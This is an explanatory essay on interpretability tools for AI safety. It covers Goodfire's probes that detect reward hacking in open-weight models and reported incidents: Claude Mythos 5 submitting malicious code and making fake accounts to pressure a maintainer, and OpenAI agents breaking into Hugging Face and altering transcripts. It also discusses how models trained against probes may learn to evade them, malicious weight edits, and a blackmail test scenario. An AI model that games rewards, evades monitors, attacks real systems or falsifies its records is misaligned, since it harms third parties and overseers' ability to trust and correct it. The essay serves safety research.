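Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designer wanted, for example by finding the answer key. The fault arises naturally in models. Goodfire tested three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples include copying a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests. The second is milder, since a model can think about the tests and still solve the problem properly.

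Commercial and safety interests overlap most in detecting cheating during training. A developer that rewards cheating pays for a training run that teaches the model to cheat. Goodfire warns that this may also push the model towards a "cheater" persona that misbehaves more widely, much as training on bad health advice led to wider misbehaviour in OpenAI's experiments. The company reports that its probes catch cheating that language models miss when they read the written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. The probes also use little enough compute to monitor a whole training run. Human reviewers couldn't work at that scale, given that just one of Anthropic's incident reviews covered 481 million transcripts.

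Such results are encouraging for monitoring everyday cheating, but rare faults are much harder to monitor. When half of all attempts involve cheating, most of a good probe's alarms are correct. If an equally accurate probe were used to detect sabotage that occurs in one attempt in 10,000, nearly all its alarms would be false, as with the misuse monitors. The developer would need a far more accurate probe or a second stage of checking, and would have few real examples of sabotage to train either on.

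### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less. Another is that somebody has to find out, and explain to the public, why Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions in a series of incidents.

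This makes the safety team's work similar to what Goodfire sells, because finding the root cause of an incident is a form of debugging. It also suggests that commercial use increases both the supply of safety research and the need for it, since more capable agents with more access cause more incidents to investigate.

One such incident took place in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5's ability to break into computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI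 (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted.

The transcripts show what the model did but not why. It may have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, in which case clearer instructions might be enough. If it knew the attack was wrong and went ahead anyway, the developer has to change the model. Lindsey cites Anthropic's review of the incident as an example of the team's recent work, and says such inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

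Interpretability evidence gives some reason to think that the model knew. In its general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. This finding makes a knowing attack more plausible, but it concerns the model's behaviour in general and doesn't show what Mythos 5 was "thinking" when it pressured this maintainer.

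By contrast, when METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reconstructed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, the investigators could not query the main model involved. Henry reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had altered.

### Training a model on its own warning signs

A developer that can detect cheating with a probe will be tempted to train the model until the probe no longer detects any. This training may make the model cheat less, or cheat in a way the probe misses.

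Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every 1,000 attempts and a probe catches 80 of them. The developer penalises every flagged attempt, and after a while the probe flags only four per 1,000. If the model now cheats less, it does so in about five attempts per 1,000, and the probe still catches 80% of them. If it has learned to evade the probe, it may cheat as often as before, with 96 cases going unnoticed. The probe flags four attempts in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which has happened.

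Bailey and colleagues, whose work Henry cites, showed that evasion is possible in practice. They reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, but only when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. Outside attackers usually have neither, but a developer that trains a model against its own probe has both and may accidentally teach the model to evade it.

Natural language autoencoders face the same danger. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, raises the concern that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would teach them to satisfy the reader, which would make audits less useful.

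Commercial pressure makes this more likely, because training on internal signals can improve a product. Goodfire, for example, reduced hallucinations partly by using probes as rewards. The danger is manageable for false claims, because developers can use web searches to check whether the model really makes fewer of them. Nobody has an equivalent check for deception, so using the same technique to reduce dishonesty could be reckless.

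Goodfire proposes some safer uses of its cheating probes, such as pausing a training run when cheating appears and repairing the faulty or impossible tasks that encourage it. This doesn't directly reward the model for hiding anything. But a developer that keeps adjusting the tasks until the probe stops detecting cheating might still indirectly select a version of the model whose cheating the probe can't detect. A second signal that is used neither in training nor to choose between versions would give some protection.

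### Better products, better attacks and clean scans

Critics warned that interpretability would help developers build more capable AI faster than it helped anyone control it. The recent evidence doesn't clearly separate these two effects. Removing the mistranslated training examples gives customers a better product but barely reduces dangerous behaviour. Stopping reward hacking helps with both, because a model that can't cheat has to learn the task.

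The two aims conflict when a finding would cost the developer money. If activations show that a model recognises its safety tests, reassuring results are weaker evidence that it is safe, and the company has to write better tests or delay the release. Customers who want the new model soon won't ask for that. Anthropic checked for this anyway, published what it found, and says it plans to check for unspoken test awareness in future audits. This is to its credit, but Anthropic could reverse that decision, and it is only one company.

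Barez and colleagues describe another risk, which grows as the tools improve. Once researchers know where a model stores a fact, they can change that fact by editing the weights. A company could use such edits to remove a hidden password or knowledge of how to make bombs, but an attacker who obtained the weights could use them to insert false information. More precise edits would be harder to notice.

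Even the best of the new tools can give false confidence. The autoencoder from the wrong layer missed the central fact about a model that researchers had deliberately corrupted. In another test, the model has a chance to blackmail a fictional engineer who plans to shut it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure found less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in its writing. One cause was sampling. If a remark takes up 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has only a 22% chance of including any of it. But the descriptions also missed the awareness at tokens right next to the remark, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An auditor who relied on the autoencoder without reading the transcript would have missed some of what the model had written.

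These tools also have trouble with the kind of system that now causes incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. Natural language autoencoders and Goodfire's probes are progress because both work on very large models. But an autoencoder can describe only selected moments of a long task, and somebody has to know which to select.

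### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues organise their survey around this question and answer it cautiously. They treat the study of a model's internal mechanisms as one method among many, to use alongside behavioural tests. They write that it is not clear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

They see an advantage, in principle, in looking inside a model, because its activations may reveal deceptive reasoning that leaves no trace in what it says or does. But they note that a monitor could track any of millions of features, that legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and that models may learn to hide what a monitor tracks. They add that a steering direction found with one set of examples often works less well on related tasks.

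For monitoring a model in use, they suggest probes, sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery. For auditing a model before release, they suggest behavioural evaluation, probes and investigations run by language models. They also list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem, so they don't claim that relying on behavioural tests alone is always a mistake.
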